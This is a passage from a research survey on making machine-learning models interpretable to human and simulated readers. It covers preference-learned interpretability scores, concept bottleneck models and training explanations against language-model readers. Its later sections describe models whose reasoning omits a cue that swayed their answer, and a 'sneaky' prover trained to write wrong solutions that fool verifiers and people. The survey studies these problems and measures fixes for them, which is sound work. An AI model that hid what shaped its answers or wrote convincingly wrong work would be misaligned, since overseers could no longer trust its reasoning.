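which is just $2x_{12} - x_5$ except when $x_{12}$ is zero. Virgolin and colleagues left formulas unsimplified to save time and to make sure that the network's counts matched what the user saw. A lender would want to simplify the final choices before anyone used them.

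ML-PIE's errors were slightly higher than those of searches that used the survey score or formula size instead. On new data, the errors were practically the same at the accurate end of the housing fronts. Halfway along the fronts, ML-PIE's mean squared error was 28.9, against 25.0 with the survey score and 24.2 with size, and these were the only two statistically significant differences on new data. On the credit data, ML-PIE's formulas were wrong for 26 to 27% of applicants, compared with 27 to 28% for the others. Virgolin and colleagues attribute the higher errors to noise in the score, which varies with dropout and changes with the user's answers, and they recommend a longer search. To avoid keeping the officer waiting, the lender could freeze her score after ten minutes and run a second search overnight.

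At the end of each run, students chose between formulas from their own run and similarly accurate ones from searches that used the other two scores, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference among the simpler formulas, which came from the middle of the front. The margins for the more complex formulas were as follows.

| Dataset | ML-PIE against the survey score | ML-PIE against size |
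|---|---|---|
| Housing | ML-PIE ahead by almost 15% | ML-PIE ahead by 20% |
| Credit | ML-PIE ahead by 10% | Size ahead by about 7% |

These gains are modest, and Virgolin and colleagues report no significance test for them. If each of the 49 housing runs contributed one independent choice, a margin would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so even the 20% lead could be chance. Several choices per run would reduce the error, but by less than adding the same number of students would. The result may have reversed on the credit data because simple sums already predict credit approval fairly well, which made minimising size enough to get a readable formula.

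### Does each user need a separate score?

To see how much the students differed, Virgolin and colleagues had each student's final network rank about 9,000 formulas from all the runs. They compared rankings with Spearman's footrule, which for an even number $r$ of formulas is

$$\frac{3}{r^2} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \left|R(f_i) - S(f_i)\right|,$$

where $R(f_i)$ and $S(f_i)$ are the positions of formula $f_i$ in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 0, unrelated ones give 1 on average and reversed ones give 1.5.

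The average difference between two students' rankings was 0.13, compared with about 0.20 between a student's ranking and the survey score's, and about 0.25 between a student's ranking and a ranking by formula size. With 9,000 formulas, 0.13 means that a formula's positions in two students' rankings differ by 390 places on average. The average is about 600 places for the survey score and 750 for size, and it would be 3,000 for unrelated rankings.

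So the students agreed with each other more than with either general score. This is a good reason to ask the intended users, but only a weak reason to give each user a separate score. One score trained on the answers of all the engineering students might have captured most of what they had in common. The final preference test doesn't show whether it would have, because the test included no formulas from a search that used another student's score.

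The main evidence for personalisation is that some pairs of students disagreed far more than the average, particularly on the credit data. A student with unusual needs would do badly with a pooled score. But a student who clicked carelessly, or answered only ten questions, would also end up with an unusual ranking. The networks' common starting point probably made the students look more alike, and random variation in training made them look less alike. Having some students repeat a run on the same dataset would have shown how much one person's score varies between sessions.

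Rosenberger and colleagues found clearer signs of differing tastes in their study of bike rental models. Almost everyone disliked models in which only the curve for wind speed had to rise or fall steadily. When the restriction applied to both wind speed and temperature, some people consistently rated the models as helpful and others consistently rated them as unhelpful. An average over all users would have hidden this split. Yet the personalised models brought no measurable benefit in the final task, so a real difference in taste can be too small to matter for the work.

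A user's preference can even mislead her. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and their explanations contained an irrelevant feature, such as the weather, that signaled the error. In a first study with 30 people, participants showed no sign of performing best with the form of explanation they preferred.

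Silva and colleagues then compared ways of choosing the form for each person. Their balanced strategy picks a form at random with probabilities

$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1 - \lambda)\, d_T,$$

where $d_P$ favours forms the person likes and $d_T$ favours forms with which she makes few mistakes. A second model predicts her next turn, and $\lambda$ is high when she will probably get it right. Suppose the probabilities for sentence, image and tree are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in $d_P$, and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in $d_T$. With $\lambda = 0.8$ the assistant shows a sentence 54% of the time and a tree 20%. With $\lambda = 0.2$, at a junction where she is likely to go wrong, it shows a sentence 36% of the time and a tree 50%.

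In this second study of 60 people, participants accepted more wrong suggestions and took longer routes when the assistant followed only their preferences than when it used the balanced strategy. But they gave the preference-following assistant more positive feedback during the drive. Giving everyone sentences worked about as well as the balanced strategy, though each group had only about 15 people if the groups were equal. One good format for everyone may therefore be enough, but finding it took a separate study of 30 people.

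ML-PIE learns from the same kind of immediate approval that misled the preference-following assistant. A simple safeguard would be to replace every tenth comparison with a simulation question about one formula, since the computer can mark the answer. If the officer keeps making mistakes on formulas rated highly by the score learned from her comparisons, the lender should stop trusting that score.

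### Accepting or rejecting a link to a concept

A formula is hard to judge when its inputs mean nothing to the reader. Hospital records contain hundreds of detailed codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, but a psychiatrist thinks about broader concepts, such as anxiety. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) build concepts of this kind from the codes with the user's help.

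Each concept is a list of codes. It is present in a patient, $c_j = 1$, if at least one code on the list appears in the record, and otherwise $c_j = 0$. A logistic regression turns the concepts into a prediction,

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(W^\top c + b),$$

where $W$ holds one weight per concept, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into a probability. With a weight of 0.4 for anxiety, 0.6 for addiction and $b = -0.5$, a patient with both has a predicted probability of $\sigma(0.5) \approx 62\%$. The psychiatrist can check the lists once and then read the model through a handful of weights.

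The aim is to make the prediction as accurate as possible while every link between a code and a concept makes sense to the user. No formula can test whether a link makes sense, so the user judges that herself. She starts each concept with one code that clearly belongs to it. The algorithm then proposes more codes for one concept at a time, and she accepts or rejects each.

A good proposal has to improve the prediction and stand a fair chance of acceptance, so the algorithm works in two stages:

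1. For every code it hasn't yet asked about, it adds the code to the list temporarily and recalculates the model's accuracy with the weights unchanged. It keeps the best 5% as a shortlist.
2. From the shortlist, it proposes the code that the user is most likely to accept.

The chance of acceptance comes from a Gaussian random field, a model in which similar items tend to have the same label. Two codes are similar if they tend to occur in the same patients. Lage and Doshi-Velez measure this with Jaccard similarity, which in its simplest form is the number of patients with both codes divided by the number with at least one. Write $y_i = 1$ for "accept" and $y_i = 0$ for "reject". In the standard form of such a field, the probability of a label for code $i$ is proportional to

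$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i'} J(i, i')\,(y_i - y_{i'})^2\right),$$

where the sum runs over the codes $i'$ that already have a label and $J$ is the similarity. An "accept" label pays a penalty for every similar code that the user has rejected, and a "reject" label for every similar code that she has accepted. The probability of acceptance works out as $\sigma(d/2)$, where $d$ is the code's total similarity to accepted codes minus its total similarity to rejected ones. Ranking codes by $d$ therefore ranks them by their chance of acceptance.

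### Building the concept of anxiety

Suppose the psychiatrist starts the concept "anxiety" with the diagnosis "generalized anxiety" and "addiction" with "tobacco use". The algorithm treats each concept's starting code as a rejected code for the others, so anxiety begins with one accepted and one rejected code. Four codes are on the shortlist because each would improve the prediction. The table gives invented values of $d$ for these four codes as the session goes on.

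| Code | At the start | After she accepts lorazepam | After she rejects insomnia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorazepam | 0.25 | | |
| Other insomnia | 0.15 | 0.40 | |
| Alprazolam (an anxiety drug) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Zolpidem (a sleeping pill) | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

Lorazepam has the highest value at the start, so the algorithm proposes it first. The psychiatrist accepts it because doctors often prescribe it for anxiety. A patient whose record contains lorazepam but no anxiety diagnosis now counts as having anxiety, and the algorithm refits the weights. It also raises the value of codes that often occur alongside lorazepam. The value for insomnia rises the most, by 0.25, because many patients take lorazepam to sleep.

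"Other insomnia" is therefore the next proposal. It would make the model more accurate, since insomnia also helps to predict psychiatric outcomes. But the psychiatrist rejects it because insomnia is a different condition. The list and the weights stay as they were, but the algorithm still learns from her answer. Zolpidem often occurs with insomnia, with a similarity of 0.35 in this example, so its value falls from 0.25 to −0.10. Alprazolam falls only from 0.30 to 0.20 and comes next. One rejection has spared her a question about a sleeping pill. (For simplicity, the shortlist stays the same throughout; the real algorithm recalculates it for every proposal.)

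An artificial dataset shows why the algorithm needs both stages. Two of its concepts affect the outcome in the same way, as anxiety and insomnia might, and each concept consists of two groups of codes that rarely occur together. An algorithm that used only accuracy kept proposing codes from the wrong concept. One that used only the chance of acceptance found codes similar to the starting code but could not find the concept's other group. With four proposals per concept, the combination identified concepts with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for accuracy alone and 89.2% for acceptance alone.

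### Thirty or forty questions to a simulated user

Lage and Doshi-Velez then used two real datasets. One has word counts from Yelp reviews of 7,496 restaurants, and the task is to tell restaurants with at least four stars from those with at most two. The other has records of 9,802 patients with depression, and the task is to predict whether a patient will receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of the first antidepressant.

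The experiments used real data with simulated users. Lage listed the correct words or codes for each concept, with advice from a psychiatrist for the medical ones, and a program accepted a proposal if it was on the list. The restaurant data had three concepts (service, ambience and food texture), and the medical data had four (anxiety, addiction, female gender and hospital visits). With ten proposals per concept, the program answered at most 30 questions for restaurants and 40 for patients.

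Two baselines also learned concepts from feedback. In one, active learning chose restaurants or patients, and the simulated user said whether a concept applied to each as a whole. The other was a topic model, which groups words or codes that occur together, and the user said whether a word or code should anchor a topic. The table shows how often each method was right about the concepts and the final outcome, where guessing would be right half the time.

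| Method | Restaurants: concepts | Restaurants: outcome | Patients: concepts | Patients: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting links | 71% | 78% | 78% | 61% |
| Labelling whole cases | 61% | 75% | 60% | 58% |
| Topic model with anchors | 60% | 81% | 65% | 61% |
| Sparse regression without concepts | – | 70% | – | 59% |
| Random forest (not interpretable) | – | 94% | – | 67% |

For the same number of answers, questions about links gave by far the most accurate concepts. The advantage could be even larger in practice, because reading a patient's whole record takes much longer than judging one code. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite experiments by Raghavan and colleagues in which people labelled features in a fraction of the time they needed for whole cases.

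But the simulation also favours the method. The "true" concepts were lists of codes, the same form that the algorithm learns, and the simulated user never made a mistake. A real psychiatrist's idea of anxiety probably isn't a list in which any single code is enough. She might accept lorazepam without thinking of the patients who take it for seizures, and the concept would then include people without anxiety. Lage and Doshi-Velez raise this possibility and leave open how accurately people can answer such questions.

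A concept can also be poor even when concept accuracy is high. In the restaurant run where the method's concepts were most accurate, the list for "service" contained only the word "reservation". The method never removes the starting word, so the user can't have accepted any additions. A diner who reads the model would wrongly assume that "service" covers waiters and managers.

The gap to the random forest is about 16 percentage points for restaurants and 6 for patients. An owner who wants to know which restaurants will do well might not accept the larger gap. Lage and Doshi-Velez suggest starting from concepts that predict the outcome better or allowing more flexible definitions that users can still check.

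### Labelling fewer situations

Later work also reduced the labeling needed in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) trains concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts from the input and then decide using those concepts alone. In a simple game, the concepts might be the position of a key and whether a door is open. An earlier training method needed concept labels for every situation the program met, which meant 1 to 15 million labels. *LICORICE* reached practically the same reward with 300 to 5,000.

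The method trains several copies of the concept predictor and asks users to label the situations where the copies disagree most. If three of five copies predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, the disagreement is $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. If all five agree, the disagreement is 0 and a label would probably improve the copies little. The method also skips situations at random while it collects candidates, because consecutive moments in a game are nearly identical.

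*LICORICE* spreads its questions throughout training, for much the same reason as ML-PIE. A program that has just started to learn meets only the situations near the beginning of the game, and if it used up its labels on those, it would have none left for the situations that a skilled player reaches. Asking all the questions in a single round cut the reward from 100% of the maximum to 53% in a task where the program balances a pole on a cart, but made no difference in a game about unlocking a door. Asking about what the search currently produces is therefore most useful when training changes which questions are worth asking.

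The labels in these experiments came not from people but from the games' own code or memory, which simulated a nearly perfect annotator, or from GPT-4o, released in 2024. With GPT-4o's labels, the program earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple games but less than 25% in the other three. Newer models may well do better. Even the small label budgets would be a lot of work for people. Each label describes one situation in full, so 300 labels with 12 concepts each require 3,600 values, which would take five hours at five seconds per value.

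### Correcting concepts and removing them

Studies with real users show that people can sometimes spot a wrong concept. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 705 people, one on fraudulent emails and one on similar species of sparrow. Some participants saw only the model's verdict. Others also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" for an email, and others could change the concepts and watch the verdict change.

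With emails, participants mainly changed concepts that the model had got wrong. When the model's verdict was wrong, participants who could see the concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict. Overall, though, participants who could change concepts were right 83% of the time, the same as those who could only see them. Across both experiments, Bogani and colleagues found that concepts helped only if people thought the task was difficult, could identify the concepts easily and interacted with the model.

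Each of these corrections changed one verdict but not the model. A developer could save them as training labels without taking more of the user's time. However, users might make fewer corrections over time. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants intervened less as they came to understand the model, though laypeople still intervened more often where its concepts were wrong.

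Correcting cases one by one is also slow when the same fault affects thousands of them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) lets the user remove a whole concept. If a model identifies waterbirds partly by the water in the background, an ornithologist can mark "water" as irrelevant. Deleting "water" may leave information about it in other concepts, so the system also retrains the model on a reweighted dataset. It measures how strongly "water" is present in every training image and weights the images so that the background no longer predicts the bird.

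To find the weights, it shuffles the bird labels among the images, which breaks the connection with the background. It then trains a classifier to tell shuffled examples from real ones. If $\eta$ is the classifier's probability that an example is shuffled, the example's weight is

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}.$$

Suppose half of the images show waterbirds and half show land birds, with 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the land birds on water. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each such image gets a weight of $25/47.5 \approx 0.53$. Waterbirds on land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each of those images gets a weight of 10. Because such large weights can make training unstable, the system also alters some of the typical images, for instance by adding a picture of bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water.

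One click from the ornithologist becomes a weight for every image. Enouen and Galhotra tested the approach with feedback from people and from a language model. In the best case, accuracy on the group of images that the model handled worst rose by 26% over the original model. The click helps only if the user judges the concept correctly. It also applies to all classes at once, so an expert who thinks that water is irrelevant for gulls but informative for ducks can't express that.

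### Moving points during training

*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) lets people intervene more directly. A neural network represents each input internally as a long list of numbers. HILL reduces these lists to two dimensions and plots each input as a dot, coloured by class, with a black border if the network gets it wrong. The user can pause training and drag single dots or a whole class. Training then continues with an extra loss that penalises differences from the user's arrangement, measured by the position of each class, how tightly its dots cluster and how far apart the classes are.

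Fourteen people used HILL on a dataset of small photographs and one of movement data from wearable sensors. They could rearrange the dots at four points in training. Most pulled stray dots towards the centre of their class, and many moved whole classes apart, such as aeroplanes and birds. Some instead grouped similar classes, with animals on one side and vehicles on the other. A few reversed their strategy halfway when it didn't seem to work.

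The best participants raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the photographs, to 87.3%, and by about 2.2 points on the sensor data, to 75%. Even the worst participants improved on ordinary training, and most of the gain came after the first rearrangement. Geissler and colleagues see this as evidence for the value of human intuition, but they compared the results with a network trained without any extra loss. Tight, well-separated classes are easier to tell apart, and a program could drag every dot towards the centre of its class without any intuition. The study didn't compare participants with such a program, so it is unclear what the people contributed.

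HILL also shows how differently people use a free-form tool. ML-PIE's students could only click left or right, so the algorithm could use everyone's answers in the same way. HILL's participants could express much more, but they sometimes gave the network opposite instructions, and some couldn't tell whether their changes had any effect. One said the network had become less of a black box, but the study measured accuracy and people's impressions, not whether they could predict what the network would do.

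## Using a language model as the simulated reader during training

Methods that question people during training get only a few dozen or a few hundred answers. A language model can read thousands of explanations cheaply, so it can check every explanation that another model writes during training. Usually, it predicts the other model's behaviour from the explanation, and the other model gets a reward if the prediction is right. The language model is a simulated reader because it takes the simulatability test that a person would otherwise take.

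Suppose the lender now uses a language model that writes a few sentences of reasoning about each applicant, followed by "approve" or "refuse". Loan officers read the reasoning to learn when they can rely on the verdict. The lender can't ask the officers to read 10,000 drafts during training, but a second language model can read them. The officers benefit only if text that helps the second model also helps them.

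### Explanations that give the answer away

A reader can predict the verdict correctly without learning anything about the model. The applicant's figures may make the verdict obvious, or the explanation may simply state it, as in "this application should be refused". The second problem is called label leakage, because the explanation gives away the model's output, or label.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that corrects for both problems. Their simulated reader was T5, a language model that is small by today's standards. It predicted another model's answer three times: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, it counted as leaking. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the reader is right about case $i$ with both texts and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the same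 for the input alone. The score is

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\underset{\text{leaking}}{\text{mean}}(a_i - b_i) + \underset{\text{not leaking}}{\text{mean}}(a_i - b_i)\Big).$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, meaning they give the answer away. For these 80, the reader is right 78 times with the explanation and 70 times without it, a gain of 10 percentage points. For the other 20, it is right 12 times with the explanation and 13 times without it, a loss of 5 points. The score is the average of these two changes, a gain of 2.5 points. Plain accuracy rises by 7 points because it counts every explanation equally, and most of them leak.

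Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. Using their simulated reader, they estimated that human-written explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Their score only keeps leakage from hiding whether the rest of the explanation is useful.

They also trained an explaining model and a reader together. For an input $x$, an explanation $e$ and the model's own answer $\hat{y}$, the explaining model had to reduce the loss

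$$-\alpha \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, e) + (1 - \alpha) \log p(\hat{y} \mid e),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an explanation that takes the reader to 90% with or without the input has a loss of zero. One that takes it to 90% with the input but only 50% without has a loss of about −0.29, so training prefers it.

The results were weak. With the more stable of two training techniques, only one of four changes in the score was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1. A negative score means the explanations made the reader's predictions worse, so even the improved explanations were misleading.

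Training on people's approval would probably not have worked better. Hase and colleagues asked online workers to rate explanations and collected 902 ratings. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, and the ratings had little relation to the adjusted score.

### Predicting a different case

Restating the verdict helps much less if the reader has to predict the model's output for a different input. Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has read the explanation of one output can predict the model's outputs for related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of it for language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanation is false, but it passes the test if the model does answer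 that penguins can fly.

In their procedure, a language model writes six or ten related questions for each explanation. People then judge which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. Let $C^*$ be the questions for which it implies one, $h(x')$ the implied answer to question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. The precision of the explanation is

$$\frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o_{x'}\big].$$

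If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. A second measure, generality, is high when the questions differ a lot from each other. The explanation "this applicant owes too much" helps a loan officer predict the model's decisions on little beyond near-copies of the same application, while "debts above half a year's income lead to refusal" helps with many other applications.

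Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually sound but led readers to a wrong prediction. Across the dataset, precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding human approval may not make explanations more precise.

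The 80% figure is for models from 2023 and may not hold for current ones. The test is still in use, and a 2026 method turns it into a reward.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training in five steps

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, applies the test to the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought. It often reads well but leaves out what determined the answer. The method repeats steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds:

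1. **Make pairs of questions.** In one version, the original question contains an inserted cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the second question is the same without the cue. In the other version, a language model writes a related question. The algorithm keeps only related questions that the simulated reader would answer differently from the trained model, so that the reader has to rely on the reasoning.
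2. **Run the model on both questions.** It writes reasoning and an answer for each. For the general questions, it produces 16 attempts at the original.
3. **Test the reasoning.** The simulated reader sees the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the second question. A comparison reader makes the same prediction without seeing the reasoning.
4. **Rewrite reasoning that fails.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites the text, up to ten times, until the reader predicts correctly.
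5. **Train on the results.** Successful reasoning becomes an example to imitate, and failed reasoning an example to avoid.

In the lender's case, the cue might be "the branch manager thinks we should approve". Without the cue, the model would refuse because the applicant's debts are too high. With it, the model approves, and its reasoning mentions only the applicant's steady income. A reader who believes that reasoning wrongly predicts that the model would also approve without the cue. The rewritten reasoning might be "The debts are too high, so I would refuse, but I will follow the manager's view." A reader who sees this correctly predicts "refuse" for the version without the cue, while the comparison reader, who sees only "approve", still predicts the wrong answer.

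Let $F_\text{reasoning}$ and $F_\text{answer}$ be 1 if the respective reader is right and 0 if not. The difference

$$F_\text{reasoning} - F_\text{answer}$$

is 1 when the reasoning actively helps, as in the rewritten version, and −1 when it misleads a reader who would otherwise have been right. These cases get extra weight, a value of 5 for $R$ in the training loss

$$-R \log p(\text{good text} \mid x) - 0.4\, R \log\big(1 - p(\text{bad text} \mid x)\big).$$

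The first term makes the good reasoning and its answer more probable, and the second makes the bad reasoning and its answer less probable. A tiny constant keeps the second logarithm finite. The training data also includes many of the second questions, paired with the model's own answers. This keeps those answers stable, so the reader isn't predicting behaviour that changes with each round.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the model should have followed the manager. A model that defers to managers can score as well as one that ignores them, as long as the reader can tell from the reasoning which kind of model it is.

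### What the training changed

Hase and Potts mainly trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The simulated readers were the largest Qwen3 model and a DeepSeek model. Each question had two possible answers, and the questions covered general knowledge, logical inference between sentences, ethics and law. Most experiments used 1,000 questions for training and 2,000 for testing.

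For cues, they measured the geometric mean of two rates: how often the reader correctly identifies that a cue changed the answer, and how often it correctly identifies that a cue did not change the answer. If the rates are 80% and 95%, the measure is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 87\%$. A reader that never reports a changed answer scores zero, even though it is right about most questions.

Training raised this measure by about 35 points on general knowledge and by 31 to 48 points on the other four datasets. On logical inference, the share of influential cues that the reader noticed rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. By the formula, those rates imply a rise of more than 50 points, so the published figures don't fit together exactly. The comparison reader hardly improved, which shows that the gain came from the reasoning and not from more predictable answers.

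Training raised the measure by 36 points for the largest Qwen3 model. The best alternative without training, a prompt that described the whole test to the model, raised it by 11. The gains from training extended to cues and datasets that it had not included. Accuracy on the questions usually fell by only one or two points.

On general counterfactuals, the reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four main datasets the improvement came from the answers themselves. On the other two, seeing the reasoning rather than the answer alone raised the reader's accuracy by 1.5 points before training, and by 2.4 and 3 points afterwards. There was no gain on general knowledge. So for questions chosen to surprise the reader, the reasoning did little to help predict the model's behaviour before or after training.

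Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. When they put the cue in the second question instead of the first, the model had to mention a cue it had not yet seen, and in tests it could only guess which one. A model can't explain the influence of every feature that a later question might change. So the lender would probably do better with questions that vary a few known features, such as debts and missed payments, than with whatever questions a language model writes.

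Rewriting was the most efficient part of the method. It raised the measure for cues to 78% in two hours. Reinforcement learning alone, which only rewards successes the model happens to produce, took more than ten hours to reach the same level, hence the claim that rewriting is five times as efficient. On new cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while after rewriting it was 133 words. Rewriting's advantage depends on how often the rewrites succeed. They almost always succeeded for cues, but only 70 to 80% of the time for general questions.

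The method barely helped with dissuading cues, which mark an answer as wrong. In this experiment the measure rose from 34% to 72% for persuading cues but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones, even though the model had trained on dissuading cues and fit those examples perfectly. Training on cues also did not improve results on general questions, and training on general questions did not improve results on cues. A model whose explanations reliably mention one kind of influence may still omit another, and an officer who has seen them mention a manager's influence could easily trust the model too much.

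The method is cheap to try. Hase and Potts provide a small version that uses a 20-billion-parameter model, takes about two and a half hours, and costs roughly \$6.25.

### Three listeners who finish the reasoning

A simulated reader can also continue an explanation instead of predicting a new case. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, call their method REMUL. A speaker model reasons its way to an answer, and the algorithm cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three listener models receive each fragment, continue from there and give their own answers. The speaker's reward is the number of matches:

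$$r = \sum_{\text{listeners}} \; \sum_{\text{cuts}} \mathbf{1}[\text{listener's answer} = \text{speaker's answer}].$$

Suppose the speaker refuses an applicant. If one listener also refuses after the first quarter, two after half and all three after three quarters, the reward is 6 out of 9.

An answer can count as a match without being correct, and training on matches alone made the speakers less accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers to the same sum didn't work well either, because the two rewards interfered with each other. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore train on matches first, then separately on the final answer, leaving the reasoning out of the second loss.

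Their measures of faithfulness included how often a model mentioned a user's hint after the hint had changed its answer. They also measured how much of its reasoning a model needed before it could answer correctly, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value suggests that the answer was settled early and the later reasoning didn't affect it. To measure legibility, they had a language model rate how easy the reasoning was to follow. The table averages the results for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems.

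| Training | Accuracy | Mentions the hint | Needs its reasoning | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| Matches only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 94.7 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 91.1 |
| Mentioning hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | – |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 94.1 |

REMUL slightly improved the scores in all four columns. The hint measure uses only cases where the hint changed the answer, and the smallest set had about 60 of these, so a gain of 2.6 points there amounts to one or two answers. The measure also just looks for phrases such as "you think" or "I agree". After training, the model changed its answer to agree with a hint slightly more often, in 41.8% of cases instead of 38.6%.

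The rise in legibility of less than one point is even harder to interpret, because the scores were above 90 before training, the score fell slightly on one of the four sets, and no person read the texts. REMUL's reasoning was usually somewhat shorter and had fewer reversals such as "wait" or "hold on", which officers might well appreciate.

Unlike Hase and colleagues' loss, the matching reward doesn't penalize leakage, so a speaker could earn all nine points by stating its answer in the first lines. The third column suggests that this didn't happen, since the model needed more of its reasoning after training.

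Using a single listener picked at random for each case removed most of the benefit. Three copies of the speaker's own model preserved the accuracy but gave smaller gains in mentioning hints than three different models did. This is a good reason to use several kinds of simulated reader, because text that only one model can follow may rely on habits that neither other models nor people share.

### Solutions that people checked in 45 seconds

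In an earlier paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and did test the resulting text on people. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether it is correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

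The aim is for the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every incorrect solution (soundness). In each round, the verifier first trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds, and the prover then trains against the new verifier. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem. If $V'$ is negative, the prover's reward is −1. Otherwise, the reward is $V'$ if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and $-V'$ if it does not. For example, an incorrect solution with $V' = 0.6$ earns the sneaky prover 0.6 and the helpful prover −0.6.

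The sneaky role is needed because a verifier trained only on honest solutions is easy to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover just for convincing the verifier, without assigning roles, and found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by giving contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When they used the prover-verifier game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those the model had written before any of this training, and far more of them were correct. But the model solved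 fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round, so mistakes that were harder for the small verifier to find were also harder for people. This finding comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. If it holds, a small model and a hurried person can miss the same mistakes. That would make the model a realistic simulated reader, but text trained to convince it could also mislead people.

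The game worked only with some verifier sizes, those with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a much smaller verifier, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings for these sizes. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the newer methods, because their simulated readers are about as large as the models they read, or larger, and may follow reasoning that a loan officer can't.

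### Does text that a model can follow help a person?

Kirchner and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that training with a language model as the reader also makes outputs easier for people to understand. But the contractors in that experiment checked solutions to school maths problems, which are right or wrong whatever model wrote them. They didn't predict how a model would behave on a new case. Neither Hase and Potts nor Sivakumaran and colleagues repeated the test with people, so all their measures of success are automated.

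Hase and colleagues' 2020 study compares people with a simulated reader on the same explanations. Three of the researchers did the simulated reader's task for 600 cases and noted whether each explanation corrected a wrong prediction, made a right one wrong, or made no difference.

| Effect on the simulated reader | Cases | Helped the person | No difference | Misled the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
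| Helped | 159 | 50 | 104 | 5 |
| No difference | 356 | 49 | 278 | 29 |
| Misled | 85 | 6 | 56 | 23 |

When an explanation helped the simulated reader, it helped the person in 31% of cases, compared with 14% when it made no difference to the simulated reader. The simulated reader's result therefore somewhat predicts whether an explanation will help a person (the rank correlation is 0.29). But about two thirds of the explanations that helped the simulated reader did nothing for the person, often because the person could already predict the answer from the input. Models were also better than people at predicting models, but worse at predicting people.

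T5 was a weak reader, and stronger models resemble people more closely. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4's judgements of what an explanation implied agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other. On factual questions, chance-corrected agreement was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between people. On a second task, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. GPT-3 agreed with people much less on both tasks.

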